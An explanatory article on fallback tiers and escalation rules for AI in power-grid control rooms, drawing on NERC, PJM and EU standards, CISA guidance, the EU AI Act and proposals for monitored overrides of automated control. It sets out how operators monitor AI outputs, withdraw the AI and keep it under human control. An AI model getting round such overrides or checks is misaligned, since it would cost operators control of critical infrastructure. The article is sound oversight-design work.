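# Fallback and escalation for AI in power grids and other critical infrastructure

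## How grids are kept secure and where AI advice enters

Fallback and escalation arrangements for AI in critical infrastructure are plans for what to do when an AI system in a control room stops working, gives a wrong answer or meets conditions that its engineers never validated it for. A fallback is a mode of operation, prepared in advance, that replaces the AI. Operators usually want several, in tiers from mild to drastic. An escalation rule specifies which measurement triggers a move from one tier to the next, after how long and on whose authority. In a power grid, a mild tier might be conservative redispatch, in which a conventional calculation with extra safety margin sets the output of power plants instead of the AI's recommendation. The most drastic tier is controlled load shedding, which deliberately disconnects some customers to keep power flowing to the rest.

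Grids had layered defences long before their control rooms used machine learning, and an AI component has to fit among them. Water networks, railways and chemical plants have comparable layers. Grids are the best main case because their physics sets hard deadlines, some of a few seconds and others of half an hour.

### What must hold at every moment

A grid's wires store practically no energy, so supply has to match demand continuously. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its primer, *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), compares each interconnection, a region whose generators turn in step, to a single large machine. The machine's speed is the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz in North America. The machine slows when demand exceeds supply, which lowers the frequency, and speeds up when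 there is a surplus.

Every line and transformer also has a limit on the power it can carry, because current heats metal. An overloaded line sags towards trees and the ground, and an overloaded transformer ages quickly or fails. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at each substation, must stay high enough for motors and lines to work properly and low enough not to break down insulation.

The grid must also stay within all these limits after losing any single major element, a requirement that engineers call N-1 security. PJM (2026), which runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of thirteen eastern US states and Washington, D.C., calls in its transmission manual for loading to stay within normal continuous ratings and, immediately after any single facility fails, within emergency ratings on everything left. Operators therefore have to act on possible failures before they happen. Software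 removes each important element from a model of the grid in turn, recalculates the flows and flags any case in which a remaining line would exceed its emergency rating. If losing line A would overload line B, the operator shifts generation while both lines are still working.

After the grid loses a component, PJM allows 30 minutes to return it to a state that could survive the next loss, so a grid can be out of N-1 security for a while without customers losing power. PJM also does not normally operate the grid to withstand the loss of two circuits on the same row of towers, even though one storm can bring down both. It may do so when it has declared Conservative Operations, a state of heightened caution.

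### How long the operator has

Operators usually have minutes to relieve an overloaded line, because metal takes time to heat. Equipment in PJM's area has several ratings. In an example from PJM's training slides, one facility at 95°F has a normal rating of 2,650, an emergency rating of 3,015 and a "load dump" rating of 3,467 (PJM expresses ratings in megavolt-amperes, a measure of total power flow). Under the default rules in PJM's manual, when flow exceeds the normal rating, operators have 15 minutes to correct it and may not disconnect customers to do so. Above the emergency rating, they still have 15 minutes, but PJM may order load shedding, which means disconnecting customers. Above the load-dump rating, they have 5 minutes, although equipment at that loading should run for at least 15 minutes without tripping. Some equipment also has a short-term rating that allows more time, typically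 30 minutes to 2 hours according to a draft of PJM's emergency manual (PJM, 2018).

Frequency changes far faster. When a large generator trips, the spinning mass of the remaining machines gives up energy, which slows the fall in frequency. NERC puts this inertial phase at 0 to 12 seconds. Governors, the speed controls on generators, then raise output over roughly 10 to 60 seconds. At a typical 5% setting, a 3 hertz drop would raise output by the generator's full capacity, so a 0.1 hertz drop raises it by about a thirtieth of that. This response stops the fall but doesn't restore 60 hertz. Central software does that over the next 1 to 10 minutes by adjusting plant output, and operators rebuild their reserves over the following hours.

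Generator trips happen daily, and this sequence deals with them. A loss too large for the governors to replace is more dangerous. Frequency then keeps falling until slowing motors have reduced demand to what the remaining plants can supply, and it may by then be so low that outages cascade or the frequency collapses altogether. In NERC's example from western North America, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after the loss. Control-room systems typically poll their measurements every two to six seconds, so they would receive between one and five new readings in that time. That is too little for an operator to deliberate on, and an AI system using the same data feed would have no more information.

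Voltage lies between the two. On PJM's 500-kilovolt network, the normal floor is 500 kV, the emergency floor is 485 kV and the load-dump floor is 475 kV, just 5% below normal. Operators have 15 minutes to correct a voltage below the normal floor and 5 minutes below the emergency floor; below the load-dump floor, they must act immediately. As voltage drops, many loads draw more current, which can lower the voltage further. PJM has no automatic load-shedding programme for low voltage and relies on correcting problems found in simulation before any failure happens. Voltage can also rise uncontrollably, as it did in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

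Frequency is nearly the same across an interconnection, so a low reading shows that supply is short but not where. Voltage and line loading are local, so if one measurement is missing, operators may not know the voltage or loading at that location.

### The conventional measures in order

| Measure | Time scale | Who or what acts | Cost to customers | Can cure | Cannot cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
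| Operator switching | Minutes | Control-room staff, with field equipment | Usually none | An overload where another path has room; a local voltage problem | A shortage of generation; anything that unfolds in seconds |
| Redispatch | Minutes, or an hour and more if a plant must start | Control-room staff and power plants | Dearer electricity | Overloads, expected N-1 violations, a gradual imbalance | A shortage with no spare plant; a frequency collapse |
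| Remedial action scheme | Usually under a second to several seconds | Automatic equipment with a preset response | Often none; some schemes disconnect load | The specific event that its designers studied | Combinations of events outside their studies |
| Protection | Usually a fraction of a second | Relays and circuit breakers | None if another path serves the area; otherwise a local outage | Short circuits; dangerous conditions at one piece of equipment | The loss of capacity that its own action causes |
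| Automatic under-frequency load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency crosses a set value | Relays at substations | Sudden loss of supply for preselected customers | A large, sudden shortage of generation | High voltage; a local overload in a grid that is otherwise in balance |
| Operator-ordered load shedding | Minutes | Grid operator and local utilities | Loss of supply, sometimes in rotation | A lasting shortage; an overload that redispatch cannot relieve in time | A collapse that takes seconds |

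Operators try switching first because it costs almost nothing. They open or close lines, switch in capacitors that support voltage, or adjust phase angle regulators, which are transformers that steer power from one path to another. If that is not enough, they redispatch, raising output on one side of a bottleneck and lowering it on the other. A more expensive plant then runs in place of a cheaper one, and customers pay the difference through the market price. Redispatch requires spare generating capacity in the right place, and cold generators take time to start. PJM normally issues a formal warning of possible local load shedding when a simulated violation has lasted nearly 60 minutes, but can issue it earlier if start-up times make the violation unlikely to be fixed within the hour.

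A remedial action scheme is automatic equipment that detects a predefined dangerous condition and takes a predefined action, such as tripping a generator the instant a particular line is lost. Because the scheme acts faster than any human, operators can load a line more heavily than they could justify without it. But it handles only the conditions it was designed for, and if the grid has changed since then, it can work as designed and still do the wrong thing. PJM reviews its automatic sectionalizing schemes, a related kind of preset network switching, every year to confirm that the analysis behind them still applies, and their owners must report any degradation.

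Protection belongs in the table, but it runs all the time and is not a step that a controller takes after redispatch has failed. According to NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), control systems adjust voltages and loadings to keep them within limits, while protection automatically disconnects elements to isolate faults or prevent equipment damage. If lightning strikes a line during normal operation, relays open its breakers before anyone in the control room has read an alarm and before any other tier has been tried. NERC told the federal energy regulator in a petition that removing the faulted equipment lowers the risk of instability and leaves the rest of the grid in service. Relays act on what they measure, regardless of the assumptions behind an AI recommendation. Advice that pushes a line past its relay setting may cause the relay to disconnect it, which shifts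 its flow onto neighbouring lines.

Relays sometimes fail, so an escalation plan can't assume that the ones it ultimately relies on will work perfectly. WECC, which oversees reliability in western North America, found that 4.3% of protection operations in the last quarter of 2025 were misoperations, a figure it rated as favourable. Six of these were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC treats these as worse than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category in the NERC data used in *NERC MISOPS*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study. *NERC MISOPS* also repeats NERC's judgement that misoperations have worsened most cascading outages. Across North America, NERC (2025) attributed 43% of 2024 misoperations to human performance, and incorrect settings alone made up 26% of the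 total.

Load shedding is the last resort because it cuts off customers' power. Automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers in steps as frequency falls past set values. Operators can also order load shedding, and a transmission owner in PJM's area must start disconnecting load within 5 minutes of receiving the order. Operators rarely do this, but the outages can be prolonged. NERC counted 22.4 hours of operator-ordered load shedding in North America in 2020, 70.5 in 2021 (all in one February cold spell), 56.5 in 2022 and none in 2023.

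### Where AI enters

The oldest role for machine learning in keeping grids secure is to supply forecasts and alarms. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a survey for the US Department of Energy, that researchers were already trying neural networks on load forecasting in 1990. The survey also covers fault detection, estimating the state of the grid from incomplete measurements, spotting oscillations, predicting equipment failures and screening contingencies. A person or a conventional program still decides what to do with the output, but errors in the output affect those decisions. If a demand forecast is too low, too few plants are put on standby. When an alarm model misses a developing fault, the operator sees no alarm, just as when there is no fault.

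AI can also recommend actions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the grid operator for most of Texas, describes decision-support systems that give operators real-time insights and recommendations at critical moments. The operator reviews each recommendation before it affects the grid. A security check can also test the proposed action, using a power-flow and contingency calculation that is independent of the AI. Both steps take time. Chen and colleagues think interfaces must let people validate what AI tools produce. This is sound advice for a 15-minute overload, but it doesn't help in a 10-second frequency event because a person has too little time to check the output.

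In the remaining role, the AI acts directly: it switches, redispatches or sheds load without anyone approving each step. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on generative AI in operations, lists balancing a power grid among the tasks that such agents might take on. It proposes describing any autonomous system by the scope of its actions, its authority to commit to them, its speed, the arrangements for overriding it, how strongly its current actions constrain later ones, and how tight its guardrails are. This description is more useful to a fallback designer than the word "autonomous", because a system that can only switch one capacitor slowly, with an operator able to reverse it, needs little fallback, while one that can redispatch a region in seconds needs a fallback that is equally fast and can take over partway through an operation.

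In practice, these roles are hard to separate, as line ratings show. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM now adjusts ratings hourly according to temperature forecasts for 47 regions. Some transmission owners also send dynamic ratings based on local weather and line sensors. These take effect automatically once they pass PJM's validation checks, unless an operator has switched to a mode that requires manual approval. None of this requires AI, but an AI forecasting model used to set ratings would change the limits that everyone else uses to judge safety, so it would have more influence than the word "forecasting" suggests.

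### What can go wrong with the answer

The simplest failure is that the AI gives no answer because the model crashes, a server loses power or a communication link drops. Grid operators know this kind of failure well from the conventional software in their control rooms. NERC counted 27 events in 2024 with a complete loss of monitoring or control. Causes included an expired licence for a secure connection and a badly configured replacement clock. A missing answer is at least easy to detect if something other than the AI checks for it.

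A late answer can mislead operators because the grid may have changed since the model read its data. If a line has tripped in that time, the advice describes the old network. Every answer therefore needs a time stamp and a deadline that leaves enough time for the fallback. For example, if an overload must be gone in 15 minutes and conventional redispatch takes 10, the AI has at most 5 minutes to answer. PJM's 2018 draft sets a similar deadline for human operators. They must shed load when a flow above the emergency rating is 5 minutes from breaching its time limit and neither switching nor redispatch is expected to relieve it.

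Other answers arrive on time but are infeasible because they require a generator to produce more than it can or assume flows that violate the laws of circuits. Dai and colleagues attribute such errors in generative models to training, which rewards output that resembles past examples and does not enforce conservation laws or capacity limits. In their view, neither instructions in a prompt nor soft penalties during training fix this. An external checker works better, though it limits the model to proposing answers. That seems the right role for any AI in a control room today, and a security check catches most infeasible answers.

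Checking advice against the grid's limits at a single moment does not reliably catch an answer that is plausible, feasible and harmful. One of NERC's worked examples shows how easily advice can get the direction of a correction wrong. An area has agreed to import 300 megawatts and is importing 310, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The area should generate 5 megawatts more, because it is importing 10 too many and its duty to help lower frequency accounts for only 5 of them. But high frequency means there is a surplus, so advice to cut generation would sound sensible, and it would break no line limit. An error this small would hurt nobody, but more dangerous ones can unfold over time. For instance, a redispatch might clear this afternoon's overload by using up the reserve for the evening peak, and a check of the afternoon alone would pass it. Dai and colleagues rightly argue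 for judging the whole loop of decisions and consequences over a long horizon, though this is much harder.

Bad input data affects all of these. Even a perfect model will give wrong advice if it receives a wrong breaker position, and a security check that uses the same position can't be relied on to catch the error. An independent method that shares the model's data is therefore only partly independent, and a fallback that uses the same corrupted measurements doesn't protect against the error. When PJM and a transmission owner disagree about a rating, PJM uses the lower one until they resolve the disagreement. This works when one value is clearly safer, as the lower line rating usually is, but when a breaker position is disputed, neither open nor closed is the cautious assumption.

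### A failed component and a failing grid

The failures above are all failures of the AI, and the grid may be healthy when they occur. The proper response is then to ignore the AI and carry on by other means, without customers noticing. Emergency measures are for a grid that is leaving its limits, and they may be needed even when every AI component is working correctly. AI fallback and emergency measures therefore need separate triggers, the measured conditions that set off an escalation. Otherwise, operators might shed load because a forecasting server has crashed, or wait for proof that the AI is broken before dealing with an overload.

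NERC's figures for 2024 show that control-room systems can fail without disrupting the power supply. There were 27 complete losses of monitoring or control, but only 0.43 hours of operator-ordered load shedding in the whole year, which NERC attributes to a generator trip followed by the failure of the units sent to replace it. These software failures are riskier than that suggests. From 2020 to 2024, the average outage of these systems, partial or complete, lasted 77 minutes. The typical outage is probably shorter, since brief interruptions may not reach the statistics, but 77 minutes is about five times the 15 that PJM allows for an overload. If a control room loses sight of the grid just as a line overheats, the software problem becomes a grid problem after 15 minutes.

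A fallback can itself turn a data failure into a grid problem. When a dynamic line-rating feed fails, PJM gives the owner 5 minutes to report it and propose interim ratings, which may be the last good values, a temperature-based forecast, or another set the owner chooses. Suppose the facility from the training slides is carrying 3,050 on a day when the 86°F ratings apply. Its emergency rating is 3,090, so the operators must clear an overload but may not shed load. If the feed then fails and the owner cautiously substitutes the 95°F ratings, the emergency rating drops to 3,015. The same flow now exceeds it, and load shedding within 15 minutes becomes a permitted remedy, although nothing on the line has changed. Keeping the last good values would have avoided this, but could have hidden a real overload if the day had warmed up. Neither choice is safe in every case, and the owner has to choose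 before the feed fails.

Grid problems can also cause AI problems. A storm that takes out lines also takes out sensors and communication links, and it leaves the network in a state that may hardly appear in a model's training data. Dai and colleagues make the general point that average performance is the poorest guide when demand surges, sensors degrade or disruptions are correlated. An AI component is therefore more likely to need its fallback during a grid emergency, when the staff who would run that fallback are already busy, than on an ordinary day.

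## What standards, laws and agencies require

Binding rules cover most of the conventional tiers, but nearly everything regulators and agencies have written about falling back from an AI component is advice. In the United States, NERC drafts reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Approved standards are mandatory and enforceable, as NERC noted in its April 2024 submission to the Department of Energy, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. In the EU, Regulation 2017/2196, the network code on emergency and restoration, binds grid operators directly.

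| Rule | What it governs | If one component fails | Review and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRC-012-2 (North America) | Remedial action schemes | The grid must still perform as required, whether the scheme fails to act or acts by mistake | Approval before service; evaluation every 5 years; functional test every 6 years, or 12 for low-impact schemes |
| PRC-006-5 (North America) | Automatic under-frequency load shedding | No separate requirement | Simulation of the design every 5 years |
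| EOP-011-4 (North America) | Operators' emergency plans, including manual load shedding | No separate requirement | Review by the regional coordinator; no fixed test interval |
| Regulation 2017/2196 (EU) | Defence and restoration plans | Critical control-room tools must survive 24 hours without their main power supply | Review of defence plans and computer simulation of restoration plans, each every 5 years; relay tests at intervals set nationally |

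None of these four texts mentions AI. They govern functions regardless of the technology that performs them, so a remedial action scheme that used a neural network would still have to meet every requirement in PRC-012-2.

### Remedial action schemes

PRC-012-2 comes closest to a binding model for an escalation rule, because it governs equipment that takes drastic action on a measured trigger without human approval. NERC's board adopted it in 2016, and FERC approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry 36 months to prepare, so the standard took effect at the start of 2021. The first five-year evaluations of existing schemes were due by the end of 2025.

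Under NERC's *PRC-012-2*, the owner of a new remedial action scheme must send a file to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees grid operation across a wide region. The file describes the conditions the scheme responds to, the actions it takes, its detection logic and settings, and the studies behind them. The coordinator has four months to review the file unless the two agree otherwise, and the owner must resolve every problem it finds before putting the scheme into service. NERC gave coordinators this job because they have the widest view of the grid and are less likely than others to have a stake in a particular scheme.

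The standard sets separate requirements for a scheme that acts when it shouldn't and one that fails to act when it should. If a single component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, avoid cascading outages, and stay within its ratings and voltage limits. If a single component fails when an event calls for the scheme, the grid must still perform as well as the planning standards require for that event.

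Owners can pass without duplicating every component. For example, they can arm more load than the scheme needs to shed, so that it sheds enough even if one relay does not respond. But if the scheme operates by mistake, it also disconnects all of the excess load. That excess grows with demand at the armed substations, so a scheme that passed at first may later trip more load than the grid can safely lose. NERC gives this as an example of why a design needs to be re-evaluated against the current grid. Schemes that cannot cause or contribute to a cascade, voltage collapse or similar instability are exempt from both single-component tests.

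The functional test checks whether the scheme detects the state of the grid, processes it correctly and acts within the expected time, using its in-service settings and logic. Owners may test it in segments, and if the scheme operates correctly in a real event, that counts as a test of the segments involved. NERC acknowledges that some regions tested more often than every six years, and describes the six-year interval as a balance between the cost of testing and the risk of hidden faults. After any operation or failure to operate, owners have 120 days to work out whether the trigger was right and whether the response helped. If they find a deficiency, they have six months to submit a plan for correcting it.

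The standard's rules on changes would matter most for AI. A change to a scheme's logic needs new approval, but a change to a threshold normally does not. In NERC's example, a scheme arms when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 500 megawatts, and lowering that level to 450 needs no review if nothing else changes. This distinction is reasonable when engineers change a threshold every few years after a study, but it fits a learned model poorly. If retraining a model counts as changing the logic, each new version needs a review that can take four months. If a model only adjusts the arming level, it could do so hourly under an exemption meant for occasional changes. Adding such a model would itself count as new logic, so the coordinator would have one chance, during that review, to require upper and lower limits on the level.

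### Load shedding and emergency plans

NERC's *PRC-006-5 — Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* requires planners to test the whole load-shedding programme by simulation. Planners first identify parts of the grid that might separate into islands. They must then show that load shedding would keep frequency within set bounds in each island when generation falls short by up to 25% of the load. The simulation must include generators whose own relays would disconnect them at a higher frequency than the standard's reference curve, because losing such a generator deepens the shortage while load shedding is under way.

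The standard has no single-component test like the one for remedial action schemes. The physical reason is that the programme is spread over many substations, so one failed relay usually affects only a small block of load. An error in the common design is more dangerous because every relay repeats it.

EOP-011-4 requires each transmission operator to have a written emergency plan covering steps such as reconfiguring the network, redispatching generation and shedding load manually. The operator must be able to shed that load fast enough for the emergency. The plan must also minimise the overlap between circuits that operators would disconnect by hand and circuits that under-frequency relays would trip. An operator who relieves an overload by disconnecting circuits assigned to the relays leaves the relays less load to shed if a power plant trips an hour later.

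The EU code is more specific about the last tier. In continental Europe, where normal frequency is 50 hertz, automatic disconnection must begin at 49 hertz with at least 5% of national load and reach about 45% by 48 hertz, in at least six steps. Regulators can check a programme against those numbers. The code also requires transmission operators to review their defence plans, which contain all their automatic and manual emergency measures, at least every five years. It prescribes computer simulation only for their restoration plans, which set out how to bring the grid back after a blackout, also at least every five years. Transmission operators must also practise moving to a backup control room every year. That exercise is the code's closest counterpart to a drill for losing an AI system, because staff have to keep running a healthy grid without their usual tools.

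### Advice on falling back from AI

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most direct official advice on AI fallback. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with eight partner agencies in seven countries, including the United States. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. The guidance covers power, water and other infrastructure, and focuses on machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

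CISA and its partners advise owners to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Owners should also work out how to bypass or replace the AI, and add the new failure states it introduces to their existing safety and incident-response procedures. Control-room operators need to know how to bypass the AI because they may have to do it at night without the data-science team.

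The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommend training to maintain those skills. They tell owners to agree with vendors on when AI features can be turned off, and to give the operator control over turning them off. Operators who cannot turn off a model embedded in a vendor's product have no fallback from it, even if their procedures call for one.

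The agencies recommend limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop because of concerns about safety and delay. Where an AI system is actively changing control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to decide when a person steps in. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

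The guidance gives few numbers. Its worked example, a fictional system for predicting generator failures, has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. But it requires only that false alarms be "rare", and it gives no level of error at which staff should stop using the system. The omission is understandable because the document covers every sector, and an error that is tolerable in a maintenance forecast might be disastrous in a voltage controller. Owners must therefore set the error threshold themselves, which is the hardest part of writing an escalation rule.

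The guidance is voluntary and, under its disclaimer, imposes no requirements. According to the document, international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing, so an owner looking for a recognised technical standard on AI in control equipment will find little. After an accident, a regulator or court could still treat the guidance as evidence of good practice, though that is different from inspecting compliance beforehand.

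### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding and addresses AI directly, but its main duties for grids do not yet apply. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers property or people's health and safety.

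An AI alarm that warns of a dangerous overload seems to qualify as a safety component. A forecast that a trader uses to buy tomorrow's power probably does not. AI-recommended redispatch is harder to classify. It could qualify under the broad wording of Article 3, since a bad recommendation might damage equipment or cut off a hospital. However, Recital 55, which is non-binding but guides interpretation, describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. A grid operator could therefore argue that redispatch is part of running the grid, so an AI system that performs it is not a safety component. The redispatch system would then carry fewer duties than the alarm, even though it has more power over the grid. That would be a strange result, so a careful operator would not rely on this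 argument.

Article 6 also exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only prepare material for a human assessment. Providers who rely on this exemption must document their reasoning. A tool that sorts old maintenance reports might qualify, but it would be hard to argue that a tool ranking emergency actions for an operator with ten minutes to choose does not materially influence the decision.

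Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and stop the system in a safe state, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Stopping an AI system that controls a grid is not always safe. During redispatch, for example, the system may lower generation on one side of a bottleneck before raising it on the other. If it halts between the two steps, the grid is short of power. Reaching a safe state then requires a fallback that completes or reverses the redispatch.

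Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback is therefore an accepted means of compliance, but a provider could try to show sufficient robustness in another way. Neither article sets a fallback threshold, a time limit or a test interval.

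These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Most grid applications come under the earlier date.

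### Who has the final say

NERC has not always emphasized the operator's role when writing about AI. Its April 2024 comments suggested that AI could make protection settings adaptive "instead of requiring people to change the protection settings", and could let less experienced operators do a senior operator's work. NERC called its view of possible applications preliminary, and a footnote says its list of them drew on a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated material. The comments are therefore weak evidence of settled policy. By November 2024 NERC had published a white paper on AI in real-time operations calling for the operator to have the final input.

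NERC can consistently give humans the final say only if that doesn't mean an operator must approve every action beforehand. The binding standards require automatic load shedding when frequency collapses, and the fast tiers of response act before an operator could check and approve anything.

Where time allows, there are good reasons to have an operator confirm the AI's advice before it is carried out. CISA and its partners argue that operators supply context, catch errors and, by staying involved, keep the practice they need in an emergency. Operators may know that a crew is working beside a line or that a meter has been misreading since morning, even if the model's data shows neither. The agencies also warn that with AI in active control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Requiring confirmation slows that escalation and makes one identifiable person responsible for the action.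 These benefits depend on operators checking the advice before they confirm it, which they may not do under pressure.

People can also exercise their judgement in advance, by approving a fixed automatic rule. PRC-012-2 already works this way, so a person has still decided that a particular generator should trip when a particular line is lost. Reviewers under the standard have months, simulation studies and colleagues who know protection and telecommunications, while an operator in a frequency emergency has seconds and incomplete information. The EU AI Act leaves room for this approach too, because Article 14 ties the degree of oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context. The article generally forbids acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have separately confirmed it, but it doesn't require such confirmation of individual results for electricity.

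Prior approval justifies automatic action only while the approved system stays the same. Reviewers can work out in advance what a rule such as "if line A trips while its flow exceeds 500 megawatts, trip generator B" will do. They can also approve a neural network that decides when to trip generator B, but they cannot list its outputs for every combination of inputs, and retraining may change those outputs. Prior approval is therefore a much stronger justification for fixed automatic fallbacks than for autonomous AI.

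On present evidence, tiers that act within seconds should keep fixed logic, and operators should confirm AI advice in tiers that allow minutes. An AI system might also propose when to arm a fast scheme, within limits that reviewers have studied. Those limits must guard against both failing to arm the scheme, which leaves it unable to protect the system, and arming it needlessly, which can trip a plant by mistake. Switching automatically from AI advice to an equally safe conventional calculation does customers little or no harm, so waiting for an operator to approve the switch would add delay for little benefit.

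### Questions about AI triggers that no rule answers

None of these standards, laws or guidance documents specifies how wrong an AI component must be, or for how long, before operators have to stop using it. The advice to set thresholds leaves open whether one infeasible recommendation is enough or whether it should take, for example, three in an hour. It also does not specify whether the shift operator needs a supervisor's agreement to withdraw the AI.

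PRC-012-2's single-component test is also hard to apply to AI models. Two servers running the same model protect against a crash, but both will give the same wrong answer to the same input. If the shared model counts as a component, it is a single point of failure, even though the servers are redundant. NERC lets the reliability coordinator decide which parts of a remedial action scheme count as components, so two coordinators could reach different conclusions about identical designs.

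Test intervals are also unsettled. A six-year interval may suit a relay whose logic stays the same, but an owner may replace a machine-learning model several times in that period. No rule specifies whether each new version needs a complete functional test or only a comparison with the previous version.

AI that only advises operators on redispatch is not a remedial action scheme, so PRC-012-2 does not cover it. No coordinator has to approve it under that standard, even if operators accept nearly all of its recommendations. There is also no return condition, meaning a requirement that must be met before an AI component is used again. An operator who withdrew a model after two bad recommendations could lawfully restore it five minutes later without any repair.

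## How an escalation rule is written

*Assured Autonomy*, a paper by Dai and colleagues, offers an outline for owners who have to write their own escalation rules. Dai and colleagues want grid operators to make fallback explicit, from conservative redispatch to automated protection and, in the worst case, controlled load shedding. The paper, posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, is conceptual and reports no grid trial.

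An escalation rule can be written as a loop of signal, trigger, action and authority. Software monitors a signal, such as the margin left before a safety limit or how often the AI's proposals run into the same constraint. When the signal crosses a trigger, a prepared action follows, and the rule specifies who may take it. Dai and colleagues describe three responses. A hard breach of a threshold narrows the actions the AI may take. If breaches persist, a conservative policy replaces the AI. If the risk stays high, a human must authorise actions before they take effect.

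Suppose an AI system can switch equipment by itself in one part of a grid. After it proposes an action that would overload a transformer, it might lose permission to open lines but keep permission to switch capacitors. After several such proposals, a conventional program would take over. If the area remained close to its limits, an operator would have to approve each action.

The outline doesn't give numbers for "persistent" or "sustained", or fix the order of the steps. In the paper's inventory example, where a factory supplies a distribution centre, the first breach already brings back the conservative policy, and a persistent one requires human authorisation. Most control rooms start with human authorisation, because operators approve AI recommendations anyway. All three responses restrict the AI but don't relieve an overloaded line, so a grid needs its emergency measures as well.

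### The Right-to-Override proposal

*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a more detailed scheme. It would let engineers, city officials and a civic board suspend the automated control of power distribution, buildings and traffic signals. Software tracks four measures, listed here with the paper's illustrative thresholds: how unequally harm falls on different groups (a ratio of 1.2), the predicted hazard rate (1 in 10,000 per hour), lost accessibility (30 minutes per day) and service quality (the threshold varies by service).

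When any monitor crosses its threshold, an escalation map selects one of three levels. Duty engineers can stop the algorithm for up to 4 hours if there is an immediate safety risk. A municipal controller can pause it for up to 72 hours over concerns about equity, accessibility or service. A civic board can hold it for up to 30 days if the harm is persistent or systemic. Each level has a fallback that engineers have validated beforehand. For power, the fallback removes machine learning from dispatch, works through a fixed list of contingencies and rotates any power cuts among customers, sparing clinics and lifts.

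The limit on unequal cuts uses a disparity ratio:

D = (energy cut from the protected group ÷ its demand) / (energy cut from everyone else ÷ their demand)

If protected customers lose 12% of their demand and everyone else loses 10%, the ratio is 1.2, which is the default cap. Mushkani offers a proof that if the fallback stays within the cap at every step, the ratio for the whole period does too. The guarantee applies only while the fallback is active, so it doesn't limit the harm done before the override. It also covers only fairness, so the cuts could be fair but too small to save the grid.

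The proof also has a gap, because it holds only if the two groups' demand stays in the same proportion. Suppose protected customers use 10 megawatt-hours in the first hour and 30 in the second, while everyone else uses 100 in each. Nobody is cut in the first hour, and both groups lose 20% in the second. The cap is met in each hour, but over both hours protected customers lose 6 of 40 megawatt-hours (15%) and the others lose 20 of 200 (10%), a ratio of 1.5. An owner who wants the cap to hold over a whole event should therefore check the running total directly.

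Mushkani tested the scheme only in simulation, with synthetic data, and there has been no pilot. The power case covers one day in 15-minute steps, with a shortage of capacity and two groups of customers. The baseline controller minimises a weighted objective that disadvantages protected customers, who lose 49.72 megawatt-hours while the rest lose 26.78. With the override, protected customers lose 14.22 and the rest 62.29, and the disparity ratio falls from 5.61 to 0.69. This shows that a cap can redistribute cuts, but the size of the improvement depends on how unfair the baseline was. Mushkani held total cuts constant at 76.51 megawatt-hours, so the simulation can't show whether an override would increase them. City staff and community organisations tried out the escalation rules in tabletop exercises but did not endorse the numbers.

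### The fields of a complete rule

The rule "if the line is overloaded, stop following the AI and redispatch" doesn't specify what counts as overloaded, so two careful operators could apply it differently in the same conditions. A complete rule names the signal and its data source, because a line may have a meter at each end and the two may give different readings. It also needs a threshold. NERC's *System Operating Limit Definition and Exceedance Clarification* (2021) explains that owners must set both a normal and a short-term emergency rating for each facility, and "overloaded" could refer to either. Typical emergency ratings last from 15 minutes to 4 hours, according to NERC's *Project 2014-03 SOL Exceedance White Paper* (2015).

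The persistence time is how long the signal must stay past the threshold before anyone acts. It prevents a single faulty reading from changing power plants' output. NYISO's *Emergency Operations Manual* (2023), from the operator of New York's grid, includes a trigger for loading that has lasted more than 30 minutes and would breach a short-term rating if another element failed. Waiting half an hour is tolerable in that case because the breach is still hypothetical. For a real overload, the persistence time must be only seconds, and the deadline for clearing the overload must run from the first high reading because the equipment has been heating since then.

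The next parts of the rule are the action and the authority to take it. The action needs a target as well as a direction. For example, when PJM orders load shedding on a line above its load-dump rating, it orders enough to bring the flow below the lower emergency rating. Authority should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, lets any team member reduce the AI's autonomy without formal approval. That is reasonable for withdrawing AI advice in a control room, where an unnecessary withdrawal wastes some fuel, but it would be reckless for load shedding.

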